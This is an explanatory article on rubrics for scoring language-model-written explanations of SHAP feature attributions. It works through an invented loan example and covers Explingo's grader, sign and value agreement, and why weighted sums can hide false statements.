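# Rubrics for judging written explanations of model predictions: faithfulness, agreement with attribution rank, and coherence for non-experts

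## From a model's prediction to a written explanation

A written explanation of a model's prediction is a short text that tells a person why a machine-learning model gave its output for one case, such as why it rated a loan applicant as risky or predicted that a student would fail an exam. In many recent systems, a language model writes this text from a table of numbers computed by a separate explanation method. A rubric for such texts lists the qualities to score and describes what earns each score. Writing a rubric takes some care because a text can match the numbers but still give its reader a false idea of the model, or be fluent and sensible but contradict the numbers.

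### Feature attributions and SHAP

The models in question take a row of facts about a case, its features, and return a number. A feature attribution is a number for how much one feature raised or lowered the model's output in that case. The features, their values and their attributions together make up the attribution table, and the explanation text is the written account that a person or a language model makes from it. (Some researchers call that account a narrative.)

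The example throughout is a loan application in which the applicant, the model and all the numbers are invented. A lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will default (fail to repay). Its average estimate, the baseline, is 0.30, and its estimate for this applicant is 0.62.

| Feature | Value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | +0.18 |
| Debt | 48% of income | +0.11 |
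| Savings | 9,000 euros | −0.07 |
| Time in current job | 1 year | +0.06 |
| Age of oldest account | 4 years | +0.04 |

The rows run by absolute size, so savings come third even though they lowered the risk.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a popular way to obtain such numbers. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The procedure starts with no information about the applicant, when the best guess is the baseline. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step.

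The size of a step depends on which features have already been revealed. Suppose the lender's model had only two features, missed payments and debt. In this illustration, the expected prediction is 0.30 when neither is known, 0.42 when only missed payments are known, 0.35 when only debt is known, and 0.59 when both are known. Revealing missed payments first raises the prediction by 0.12. Revealing them after debt raises it by 0.24, from 0.35 to 0.59, because in this model missed payments raise the prediction more for someone who already owes a lot. SHAP averages the two orders and gives missed payments 0.18. Debt contributes 0.05 when it comes first and 0.17 when it comes second, for an average of 0.11.

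The general formula does the same for any number of features. Write *F* for the set of all features and *v(S)* for the expected prediction when one knows only the features in a subset *S*. The attribution of feature *i* is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when *i* is revealed and the features in *S* are already known. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With five features, there are 120 orders, and 16 subsets to evaluate for each feature.

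Because of this construction, the attributions sum to the difference between the baseline and the prediction. In any single order, the steps lead from one to the other without a gap, so they sum to that difference, and averaging over orders doesn't change the sum. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. In the loan case, 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.11 − 0.07 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.62.

In a text written from the table, "raised the risk" always means raised it relative to the baseline. In the version of SHAP for tree-based models, the baseline is the mean prediction over the training data, as *mSHAP* (2021) explains. A text that covers only some of the features leaves part of the difference between the prediction and the baseline unexplained. The four largest attributions here sum to 0.28, out of a total of 0.32.

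### Why the numbers become text

A table with five rows is easy to read, but real tables often have dozens. The bar chart that usually displays them becomes unwieldy beyond about 100 features, according to MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) also give a legal motive for written explanations in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (XAI is short for explainable AI). They cite the European Union's data protection regulation, which requires those who process personal data to inform people in clear and plain language.

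Martens and colleagues also tested whether text helps by asking 68 lay readers to play a bank employee and answer questions about credit decisions, with a SHAP chart for some cases and a text by GPT-4 for others. When asked to pick the sentence that best summed up why an applicant got a good or poor assessment, 83.8% chose correctly from the text and 33.8% from the chart. The gap was smaller, 64.7% against 48.5%, when the question was how a change in two features would affect the decision. On a third question, about matching a statement to the explanation, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to end each text with a summary, which probably raised the texts' score on the first question a little, but the chart's score was still poor.

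How much a written explanation helps depends a good deal on the reader. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople rated SHAP charts as more understandable when a text related them to the reader's own context, while experts preferred something more succinct. In studies with 818 non-experts, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found that charts with explicit attribution values improved comprehension, so the numbers are not always the obstacle. The case for text is strongest when the table is long or the reader has never seen an attribution before.

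Developers can ask a language model to explain a prediction directly, or they can give it a finished attribution table to put into words. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) start from the table because they saw a risk of inaccuracy and invention in direct explanation. In their house-price example, the table lists a living area of 2,090 square feet with an attribution of $16,382.07 and a second floor of 983 square feet with an attribution of $16,216.99. The language model turns this into a sentence saying that the living space adds about $16,400 to the predicted price and the second floor about $16,200. The language model can then introduce errors only when putting the table into words, and anyone who has the table can check the result.

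### Where errors enter

An explanation passes through three links. An attribution method turns the model's behaviour into a table, a language model turns the table into a text, and a reader turns the text into a belief about the decision. Each link can fail while the other two hold. (A wrong prediction is a separate matter. If this applicant goes on to repay every euro, a correct account of why the model gave 0.62 remains correct.)

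Approximation is the weak point in the step from model to attribution table. Exact SHAP values are hard to compute, so software often simplifies, for example by treating features as independent even when they are related, as a person's debts and savings are. The resulting error varies with the setting. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examines features inside a language model, a case far from loan tables, and reports that SHAP tracked the effects of direct interventions moderately well on importance but hardly at all on direction. A language model that receives only a faulty table cannot check it against anything else, so it will repeat the errors in fluent prose.

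Errors between table and text are easier to see, because readers can compare the two directly. The example loan story in Martens and colleagues says the applicant lives in their own house, though the table lists "rent" under housing. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) shows a text about a student with three faults: a wrong value for how often the student goes out, a reversed direction for weekend drinking, and two features in swapped order of importance. Their automatic check flagged 31 of 100 texts by DeepSeek-V3-0324 as departing from the table somewhere. That figure is on the high side, since He and Martens deliberately chose the worst of four runs and some flags were the checker's mistakes, but a few unlucky drafts can't explain it.

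Some of these errors match what most people would expect. In one of He and Martens' cases, the table showed that a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the language model wrote that it had lowered the chance. A text can also give a reason that was never in the table. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) treats protected attributes separately because its prediction models never received them, so any mention of one in a text was added by the language model. An applicant who reads that her sex counted against her might blame the lender's model, even though it had no such input.

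Even a correct explanation can leave its reader with nothing, or with a mistaken belief. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes an example from charts, in which SHAP computes correct values for languages written from right to left, but the plotting software separates the letters and misaligns the labels. Failures in written explanations are harder to see. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether texts about electricity forecasts helped readers with five tasks, such as judging how far off a forecast was. The method used to write the texts had earned high marks for quality, but the texts improved accuracy on none of the tasks, while readers' confidence rose. The readers were language models standing in for non-experts, so the result suggests a risk for human readers but doesn't establish it.

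### Faithfulness and plausibility

The word "faithful" covers two of these links in the literature, often without notice, and a rubric has to keep them apart.

A text is faithful to the attributions if the features it mentions are in the attribution table, with the same values, directions of effect and order of importance. The text about family support fails this test, and anyone with the table can confirm that in a minute without knowing anything about the model.

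Faithfulness to the model means that the explanation reflects how the model actually behaves on this input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe this stricter sense of faithfulness in terms of the model's true reasoning process. A text can match the attribution table without being faithful to the model. Suppose that the lender's model uses debt but not time in the current job, and that people new to a job tend to carry more debt. Learning that the applicant has been in the job for one year then shifts the expected prediction, so under Lundberg and Lee's definition the feature can receive an attribution of +0.06. A text that gives the short time in the job as a reason would match the table, yet changing only that fact would leave the prediction the same. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, check texts against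 the SHAP table and note that the result carries over to the model only on the assumption that the table is itself fully faithful.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, "regardless of whether the model was correct or whether the interpretation is faithful", in the words of *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). In a survey by Martens and colleagues, lay readers found GPT-4's explanations convincing 93.2% of the time, but they saw only the features and the explanation, with no attributions to compare it to. If an explanation had reversed the direction of every feature's effect, readers might have found it less convincing, but only if the reversals seemed odd to them.

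An explanation can even become more plausible because it is less faithful. The change that made the sentence about family support false also made it more believable, and it hid from the reader the most useful information in the table, which was that the model behaved strangely. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

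### Four texts about one loan

The four explanations below are for the example loan application. Each covers the four features with the largest attributions and leaves out the age of the oldest account. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also limit their explanations to four features to keep them short.

Text A is correct and in plain words:

> The model estimates your risk of not repaying this loan at 62%, compared with an average of 30%. The main reason is that you have missed three payments, and the second is that your debts come to 48% of your income. Your savings of 9,000 euros lowered the risk somewhat, and having been in your job for only one year raised it by slightly less.

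Text B makes debt the main reason and puts the missed payments second:

> The model estimates your risk of not repaying this loan at 62%, compared with an average of 30%. The main reason is that your debts come to 48% of your income, and the second is that you have missed three payments. Your savings of 9,000 euros lowered the risk somewhat, and having been in your job for only one year raised it by slightly less.

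Text C has the savings raising the risk:

> The model puts your risk of not repaying this loan at 62%, compared with an average of 30%. The main reason is that you have missed three payments, and the second is that your debts come to 48% of your income. Your savings of 9,000 euros raised the risk somewhat, and having been in your job for only one year raised it slightly less.

Text D is correct, in technical terms:

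> The model predicts a 0.62 probability of default in this case, compared with its average output of 0.30. Three payment delinquencies have the largest effect, with a Shapley value of +0.18, followed by a debt-to-income ratio of 0.48 (+0.11). Liquid assets of 9,000 euros lower the prediction (−0.07), but an employment tenure of one year largely offsets this (+0.06).

Texts B and C each contain one planted error, a mistake made deliberately to test whether a scorer notices it. The applicant has never seen the table, so they could not tell from the wording that either text is wrong.

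## Writing criteria that can be scored

Before a grader can turn the errors in texts B and C into scores, the rubric's designer has to make several decisions. The same text can score well or badly depending on those decisions.

### The parts of a rubric

A rubric is a set of criteria plus a rule for combining their scores. Each criterion specifies a quality, the unit the scorer judges (a claim, a feature or the whole text), a scale, anchors that describe what earns each score, and the evidence the scorer may look at. The table below shows these parts for two illustrative criteria that would suit the loan texts.

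| Part | Direction of effect | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The text is right about whether a feature raised or lowered the risk | The sentences fit together without contradictions, false contrasts or gaps |
| Unit | Each feature in the text | The whole text |
| Scale | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Anchors | 1: the stated direction matches the sign in the table; 0: it does not | 2: no faults; 1: one fault that a reader can get past; 0: a contradiction, or several faults |
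| Evidence | The text and the attribution table | The text only |
| Role in the total | A single 0 fails the text | Counts only if the text has passed |

The choice of unit can change a score greatly. Text C gives a value and a direction for each of four features, but gets one direction wrong. It scores 0 if judged as a whole and 75% if judged by feature, with three of four right. If the scorer counts every value and every direction as a separate claim, it scores 87.5%, with seven of eight right. The applicant reads the same false sentence about savings in each case. Small units are useful because they show where the error is, but a writer can raise the share of correct claims by adding easy ones. Counting the prediction and the average as two more claims would lift text C to 90%.

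Anchors matter because scorers without them make up their own. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) note that people who evaluate generated text usually have no specific training, so they decide the exact criteria themselves. The paper's own rubric, for explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions, borrows from education, where teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays. The researchers worked through Dawson's (2017) list of design questions, such as how many levels of quality to distinguish, which examples to show scorers, how much expertise scorers need, and who may see the rubric. They gave scorers examples of acceptable and unacceptable explanations and kept the rubric from the people and language models who wrote the explanations.

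The evidence a scorer needs is easy to overlook. Text A says that the applicant has been in the job for "only one year". A scorer can confirm the year from the attribution table but not the "only", because the table doesn't show how long other applicants have been in their jobs. The table used by He and Martens avoids this problem by including each feature's average. For some criteria, the scorer should see less. A scorer who knows that text C is wrong about savings may also mark down its coherence, which counts the error twice.

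### Which qualities researchers score

*A Survey on Explainable AI Narratives based on Large Language Models* (Silvestri, Vineis and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems in which a language model puts an existing explanation into words. It sorts the ways of evaluating these systems into three dimensions. According to He and Martens, these are faithfulness to the explainer (here, to the attributions); linguistic realization, which includes fluency; and human utility, such as whether the text suits the way its readers think.

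Few studies assess faithfulness, linguistic quality and human utility together. Of the seven studies that He and Martens cite as examples, four assess faithfulness, five linguistic quality and four human utility. Only one, on a system called MAINLE, assesses all three. A rubric designer who borrows criteria from a single study will therefore probably leave something out, often human utility.

Researchers also use the names of criteria inconsistently. Some use "fluency" for single sentences and "coherence" for how all the sentences work together, while He and Martens use "coherence" to cover grammar, fluency and logical flow. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025), a survey, classes comprehensibility as qualitative and plausibility as quantitative, although a plausibility score still depends on someone judging how convincing the text is. Two studies that report high coherence scores may have measured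 different things, so a rubric should define its terms even when they look obvious.

### What code can score and what needs judgment

A short program can count words and get the same answer every time. It can also compare a stated value or direction with the attribution table, once someone has worked out what the text states. He and Martens use a language model to read the text and fill in a small record for each feature, then apply a fixed rule to make the comparison. Any error in the score then comes from the language model's reading of the text.

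Coherence has so far been hard to score. One candidate measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the text well. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used it to measure whether the assumptions in a text were plausible, but it worked poorly when those assumptions were embedded in whole paragraphs. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) shows that tautological text, which explains nothing, can equal or beat a real explanation on standard measures based on word frequency or token probability. It proposes seven automatic measures of narrative quality instead, covering continuous structure, cause and effect, fluency and varied vocabulary.

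These criteria may well describe a better story, but the cause-and-effect criterion needs care in a rubric for attribution texts. A SHAP table shows that savings lowered the estimated risk by 0.07, but it doesn't show why. A writer who supplies a reason to earn a higher score adds a claim the scorer can't check against the table.

Older measures such as METEOR compare a generated text with a reference written by a person. Zytek and colleagues note that this is impractical in deployment, where nobody has written a reference for each new prediction. A person or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score a text against a rubric) therefore scores coherence.

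### Explingo's four criteria

Explingo, which Zytek and colleagues published in December 2024, is a complete system that applies these choices. Its Narrator writes explanations from SHAP tables, and its Grader scores them on four criteria. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Criterion | What earns the score | Scale | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if all stated values, contributions and directions are correct, even if some features are missing; otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 | 4 |
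| Completeness | 2 for all features with their values and directions; 1 if all features appear but a value or direction is missing; 0 if a feature is missing | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Fluency | How well the style matches a few hand-written examples | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| Conciseness | How few words the text uses per feature | 0 to 4 | 1 |

Separating accuracy from completeness was sensible because it keeps a short text from counting as false. But the definition of accuracy does not include rank. Text B calls debt the main reason even though missed payments had the larger attribution. It still earns full marks for accuracy because all its values and directions are correct. It also earns the same marks as text A on every other criterion because it contains the same words in a different order.

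The completeness score depends on which features the Grader receives. Explingo passes on only the features with the largest contributions, and the designer chooses how many. If the Grader receives the top four rows of the loan table, all four loan texts are complete. If it receives all five, each text scores 0 because it leaves out the age of the oldest account.

Zytek and colleagues first planned to define fluency as how natural a text sounds. After talking to users, who preferred different styles, they decided to have each user supply examples instead. A lender who supplied examples in the style of text D would therefore find text D the most fluent of the four. That may be what the lender wants, but it doesn't show that an applicant can read the text.

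Conciseness is the only criterion that code computes alone. Let *L* be the number of words in the text, *F* the number of features in the table, and *L*<sub>max</sub> the longest ideal number of words per feature. The score is

$$S = \begin{cases} 4 & \text{if } L \le F L_{\max} \\ 4\left(2 - \dfrac{L}{F L_{\max}}\right) & \text{if } F L_{\max} < L < 2F L_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{if } L \ge 2F L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

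Suppose the lender allows 15 words per feature, or 60 words for four features. Text A has 65 words and scores 4 × (2 − 65/60), or about 3.67. Text D, the technical one, has 59 words and scores the full 4. It scores slightly higher because jargon is compact, which is a poor result if the reader is an applicant. A word limit is still useful, but the rubric also needs a readability criterion.

### How well the Grader worked

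To test the accuracy criterion, Zytek and colleagues prepared 50 pairs of a SHAP explanation and a text, and labelled them by hand. Thirty-four of the texts were accurate, though some gave rounded values or only some of the values. Eight had wrong values and eight had wrong directions. The researchers prepared another 50 pairs to test the completeness criterion. For each criterion, they started by asking GPT-4o a simple question, compared its scores with the labels, and rewrote the prompt until the two agreed on at least 95% of the pairs. The final agreement was 96% for both.

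The Grader did well, passing only one of the 16 inaccurate texts and rejecting only one of the 34 accurate ones, but a grader that approved everything would still have agreed with the labels 68% of the time. The researchers also measured agreement on the same pairs they had used to improve the prompt, so it is probably lower for new texts. They planted errors in values and directions, and did not test whether the Grader catches errors of rank.

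Fluency had no human labels of this kind, so Zytek and colleagues checked whether the Grader gave higher scores to texts in the same style as the examples than to texts in other styles. It did, and the difference grew with the number of examples up to about five. They also had the Grader score each text five times and planned to raise an alert if fewer than four scores agreed, but at least four always did. Repeated scores can agree and still be wrong, as some of the results below show.

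The prompt revisions were more informative than the final percentage. At first, the Grader often missed a wrong direction if the values were correct, the same error as in text C. It also marked texts as inaccurate for leaving out some values. When scoring completeness, it overlooked missing features until the prompt made it list the features and consider them one by one. When scoring fluency, it gave too much weight to the topic, and the researchers had to tell it to ignore that. Newer models may not make these mistakes, but asking about one thing at a time takes little effort and would help human scorers too.

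In earlier work, Zytek and colleagues proposed three levels of accuracy: inaccurate, accurate but misleading, and accurate. They later dropped the middle level because "misleading" was so subjective that neither people nor language models could apply it consistently. But a text can still mislead with true statements, for example by mentioning a minor feature and leaving out a major one. A designer would do better to make each such case its own criterion. Two scorers with the same attribution table should easily agree on whether a text leaves out a feature with a larger attribution than one it includes.

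Comparative words caused a different problem. The Grader's average accuracy score was 0 on one set of texts about whether PDF files contained malware. Zytek and colleagues suspect phrases such as "the larger file size", because the Grader had no information about how large such files usually are. This can't be the whole explanation, because a sample text for their other PDF dataset also calls the file sizes "larger", and that dataset received full marks for accuracy. The Grader may have treated the same kind of claim inconsistently because it couldn't check it in either dataset. A designer can add averages to the table or tell the writer to avoid comparisons.

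The Grader also gave 0 to a correct text. The text said that a mushroom's lack of odour and its broad gills had both raised the predicted chance that it was poisonous, which matched the table. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was being cautious about a dangerous subject. It may also have relied on prior information about mushrooms instead of the table. In either case, the instructions should tell the scorer to judge accuracy against the table, even when its contents look odd.

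### Why a weighted sum can hide a false statement

Zytek and colleagues multiply each score by its weight and add up the results:

$$G = 4A + 2C + F + S$$

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* completeness, *F* fluency and *S* conciseness. The weights offset the different scales, so each criterion contributes up to 4 points and the maximum is 16. An inaccurate text therefore loses only 4 points and can still score 12. When the Narrator worked without examples, its texts scored full marks for accuracy and completeness but averaged only 11.3 overall, because they were long and not in the desired style. Text C would score higher, at 11.7, despite its false statement about savings. It would get full marks for completeness and fluency, and 3.73 for its 64 words.

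The same thing happened when Zytek and colleagues compared ways of prompting the Narrator. With five hand-written examples in the prompt, the average total rose to 13.7, but accuracy fell to 3.11 out of 4 because the Grader judged about 22% of the texts inaccurate. The prompt without examples had a much lower total, although the Grader found none of its texts inaccurate. Some of the 22% were probably the Grader's own mistakes, like the one about the mushroom. But a designer who chose a prompt by its total would have made the same choice even if all of those texts had been inaccurate.

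Zytek and colleagues suggest using the Grader as a safeguard, so that a user sees the ordinary chart whenever a text scores below some threshold. With these weights, no threshold on the total works. A threshold of 12 or lower can let some inaccurate texts through, while a higher one rejects them all but also rejects the average text from the prompt without examples, which is accurate and complete.

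Explingo lets the designer change the weights. For an accurate text to always beat an inaccurate one, accuracy would have to be worth more than the other three criteria combined, which means more than 12 points. A designer who wants that guarantee might as well require a text to be accurate before scoring anything else.

The criteria can also conflict. He and Martens had a language model revise 100 texts in response to comments on their faithfulness, then added a second critic that commented only on coherence. With Mistral Medium 3.1, the number of texts that their automatic check found unfaithful after two rounds rose from 5 to 41. The increase was smaller with the other four models, but the number at least doubled for each. Some of the coherence critic's advice was stylistically reasonable, such as grouping all the factors that helped an applicant, but following it meant the factors were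 no longer in order of importance. If a rubric adds the two scores together, a system can gain points for smoother prose while its texts become less faithful.

### Requiring a pass

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues have scorers answer a series of yes-or-no questions and rate an explanation as bad at the first failure. The explanation must first contain a choice and a reason for it. It must then pass on grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. If it offers evidence, the evidence must be plausible, and if it tries to persuade, its stance must be clear.

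They chose these eight qualities from a longer list drawn from psychology, explainable AI, language generation and education. They left out clarity because it was too vague, and fidelity because it concerns the inner workings of AI models and was too specific for a general rubric. Omitting fidelity makes sense for their purpose, but it means the rubric doesn't check whether a text matches the attributions. Text C might fail on plausibility, since savings rarely make a borrower riskier. But if the attribution table did show savings raising the risk, a correct text would fail for the same reason.

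Two expert evaluators applied the rubric to 920 explanations. Their average agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the individual components and qualities. These figures come from a measure that the researchers designed themselves, because standard ones don't suit nested categories, so they are hard to compare with other studies. Most explanations also fell into the same category, which tends to make agreement easier. The researchers wanted a rubric simple enough for anyone, but the agreement between two experts doesn't show whether they succeeded. (When they included GPT-4o in the comparison, their first measure stayed at about 0.85, while a stricter second one gave 0.476.)

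The results also show a drawback of making every criterion a requirement. Bad explanations were rare, but those written by language models nearly always failed because they were not concise. An explanation that repeats the question therefore gets the same label as one that makes no sense. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that a finer scale would be desirable, but say that developing a reliable one needs much more research.

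For attribution texts, a mixed rule works better. A text must be faithful to the attribution table to pass, and only texts that pass are scored for coherence and readability. Text C fails, however well it is written. Text D passes but loses points for its vocabulary, a fault the lender can weigh against other things.

A pass requirement makes the scorer's mistakes more harmful, however. On the mushroom texts that Zytek and colleagues found to be misgraded, the Grader's accuracy score averaged 1.76 out of 4, so a strict requirement would have rejected more than half of them. Some human-written texts would fail too. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had people write texts about predictions for students, and the stated directions matched the table for 94.4% of features. If each text covered four features and none had two errors, about 22% of the texts would fail, though some of the mismatches may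 be errors in the automatic reading. Wrongly rejecting a text does little harm if a chart replaces it, as in Explingo. If there is no fallback, someone should check the failed texts before discarding them.

### Learning the weights from a checklist

A designer can learn the weights from human ratings instead of choosing them by hand. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) break a broad question such as "how coherent is this summary?" into a checklist of narrow yes-or-no questions. A language model answers them, and a small statistical model turns the answers into a score. The small model is trained on summaries that people have rated from 1 to 5. The researchers can then use SHAP on this model to see which answers raised or lowered the score.

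Nguyen and Ghose compared four recent language models as judges, including Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol. The average agreement between judges was 0.84 with an ordinary scoring prompt and 0.96 with the checklist and learned weights. Agreement is 1 minus the average gap between two scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two judges who gave every summary a 3 would therefore agree perfectly, and Nguyen and Ghose warn that the figure means little without a comparison to human ratings. In that comparison, the learned weights also came closest to the human scores on all four qualities tested.

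The simplest way to score a checklist is to take the share of "yes" answers, which gives every question the same weight. On coherence, these scores were further from the human ratings than those from the ordinary prompt. A summary can pass several minor checks and still fail the one that readers care about most. All these results come from a single dataset of summaries, so the same weights, or even the same advantage, may not carry over to explanations of predictions.

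Learned weights also depend on what the human raters could see. If the raters had seen the loan texts without the attribution table, they would probably have given text C about the same marks as text A, and the statistical model would have given little weight to a wrong direction. A designer who learns weights should use them for coherence and readability, which people can judge from the text alone, and keep faithfulness to the table as a separate requirement.

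## Do the stated reasons match the attributions?

If faithfulness to the attribution table is a pass requirement, scorers need a more dependable way to check it than an overall impression of the text. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, asked experts and laypeople to rate short explanations from 1 to 5 for factual correctness. Explanations that a language model had written from SHAP results received an average of 2.35 from experts and 3.29 from laypeople. Even among the three most consistent experts, agreement on the correctness of SHAP explanations was only 0.295, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The study included just five SHAP cases, so the averages are rough. The rating task was difficult because raters had to reduce several statements, some right and some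 wrong, to a single number.

Checking the stated reasons against the attributions is easier when the scorer breaks the explanation into separate claims and looks up each one in the attribution table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated this in December 2024. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* and a paper by He and Martens have since used the same method, with small changes that can alter the scores.

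### Breaking a text into claims

In this method, a language model reads the text and, for each feature it finds, records the value (if given), the direction of the effect (+1 or −1), the importance rank, and any background reason for the effect. A short program then lists every value, direction or rank that differs from the attribution table.

The extractor receives a list of all the model's features with their descriptions, which helps it recognise the "liquid assets" in text D as savings. It doesn't receive the attributions, because it might use them to fill in the right answer where the text was vague or wrong, and the error would not be recorded.

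For text C, leaving out the order of importance, the comparison looks like this:

| Feature | Value in text C | Value in table | Direction in text C | Direction in table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | + | + |
| Debt | 48% of income | 48% of income | + | + |
| Savings | 9,000 euros | 9,000 euros | + | − |
| Time in current job | 1 year | 1 year | + | + |

The program finds one mismatch, in the direction given for savings. The version by He and Martens reports it in a fixed sentence that names the feature and the type of error. That is enough to decide a pass or a fail, but adding the table's value for savings (here, −0.07) takes no extra work and shows whoever revises the text what to change.

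The direction of a feature's effect depends on which outcome is being explained. "Your savings helped your application" and "your savings lowered the risk" mean the same thing, but an extractor could record a plus for one and a minus for the other. When there are two possible outcomes, switching from one to the other reverses the sign of every SHAP value. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues therefore told their writers to describe every effect in terms of the same outcome, which in the loan case is default.

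The instruction doesn't always work. Feustel and colleagues flipped the axis of their SHAP charts so that positive bars pointed to the good outcome. Their language model sometimes still read the bars the usual way, even though the prompt explained the change. A table that spells out "raised the risk" or "lowered the risk" in each row makes this mistake less likely.

### Sign agreement and value agreement

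Sign agreement is the share of stated features whose direction of effect matches the table. Value agreement is the share of stated feature values that match it. Write *D* for the table's features that have a direction in the text, and *V* for those that have a value in the text. Then

$$\text{SA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j \in D}\,[s_j = s_j^*] \qquad\qquad \text{VA} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j \in V}\,[v_j = v_j^*]$$

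Here *s<sub>j</sub>* and *v<sub>j</sub>* are the direction and value of feature *j* in the text, and the starred versions are those in the table. Each bracket equals 1 if the text and table match and 0 if they don't.

| Text | Sign agreement | Value agreement | Features not in the table | Result of these checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 0 | Pass |
| B | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 0 | Pass |
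| C | 3 of 4 (0.75) | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 0 | Fail |
| D | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 0 | Pass |

Text B passes, as it did under Explingo's accuracy criterion, because the order of importance should be measured separately, by rank agreement. Text D also gives the four attributions, which a scorer should check too, and all four match. The prediction and the average are also correct in every text.

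The list of mismatches is more useful than the fraction for judging a single text, while the fractions are better for comparing systems. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had four language models each write 60 texts about football awards, credit decisions and student exams, with four features per text. Average sign agreement was between 0.96 and nearly 1.00, and value agreement was in about the same range. People who wrote texts from the same tables did about as well on signs (0.97) and slightly worse on values (0.93 to 0.95).

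These results depended on a prompt that told the language models to make each feature's direction and importance clear. With a minimal prompt and the same data, sign agreement fell to between 0.77 and 0.92, depending on the model. A lender that finds reversed directions in its texts should therefore check its prompt before looking for another model.

Some of the recorded errors may be vague sentences. In the original method, the extractor can leave a value blank but has to choose plus or minus for the direction. A sentence such as "your time in the job also played a role" gives no direction, so the extractor has to guess, and the scorer counts a wrong guess as a false statement by the writer. It is better to let the extractor record the direction as unclear, so that the scorer can treat the sentence as incomplete.

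### Values the text leaves out

Many good explanations don't give every value. A writer may prefer "high debts" to "debts of 48% of your income". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues let their writers choose whether to include values, so that the texts would not fill up with numbers. Researchers disagree about how to score omitted values.

An invented text about the four loan features correctly mentions three missed payments, wrongly gives the savings as 19,000 euros, and describes the debts only as "high" and the time in the job only as "short". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave the two missing values out of the calculation, as does *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, while He and Martens count them as correct.

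| Rule for unstated values | Calculation | Value agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Count them as correct | (1 + 2) of 4 | 0.75 |

The gap between the two rules grows as a text gives fewer values. If a text gives none, its value agreement is undefined under the first rule and 1.00 under the second. He and Martens report value agreement of 0.990 for the texts they started from. If those texts had left out half of their values, the same errors would have produced 0.980 under the first rule. The difference is small because wrong values are rare, but it would matter for a writer that got more values wrong.

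The score also depends on how the values are averaged. Suppose one text states a single value, which is wrong, and another states four, all correct. Scoring each text separately and then averaging, as in Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' results, gives 0.50. Pooling the five stated values gives 0.80. The method used by He and Martens pools all eight features and counts the three unstated values as correct, which gives 7 of 8, or 0.88.

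The better rule for faithfulness is to leave out missing values, because the score then covers only what the writer claimed. Under either rule, writers can still raise their score by deleting a value they are unsure of. This is fair because a missing value does less harm than a false one, but a completeness criterion should record the omission. The simplest report avoids the problem by giving both counts: "one of two stated values correct, two values not stated."

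A rubric should also have a rule for rounding. If a text describes 48% as "almost half of your income", the extractor might record 50%, and an exact comparison would mark a reasonable phrase as an error. A designer can avoid this by rounding the table's entry to the precision of the text before comparing the two.

### Features that are not in the table

Adding the sentence "Renting your home also raised the risk" to text A would leave its sign agreement at 4 of 4, because the lender's model has no feature for renting and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave such features out of the calculation. They found few such features, so leaving them out hardly affected their averages. But the added sentence could be the most harmful one in the text for the applicant, who might spend money or effort changing something the model doesn't use. A rubric should count invented features separately and fail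 any text that has one.

Whether a feature is invented depends on what the writer received. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, the writers received the three largest attributions and the person's full profile, and their texts often mentioned other facts from the profile. A scorer can check the values of those facts, as the researchers did, but the writers never saw the attributions for them. If a text says one of these facts raised or lowered the prediction, the writer guessed the direction.

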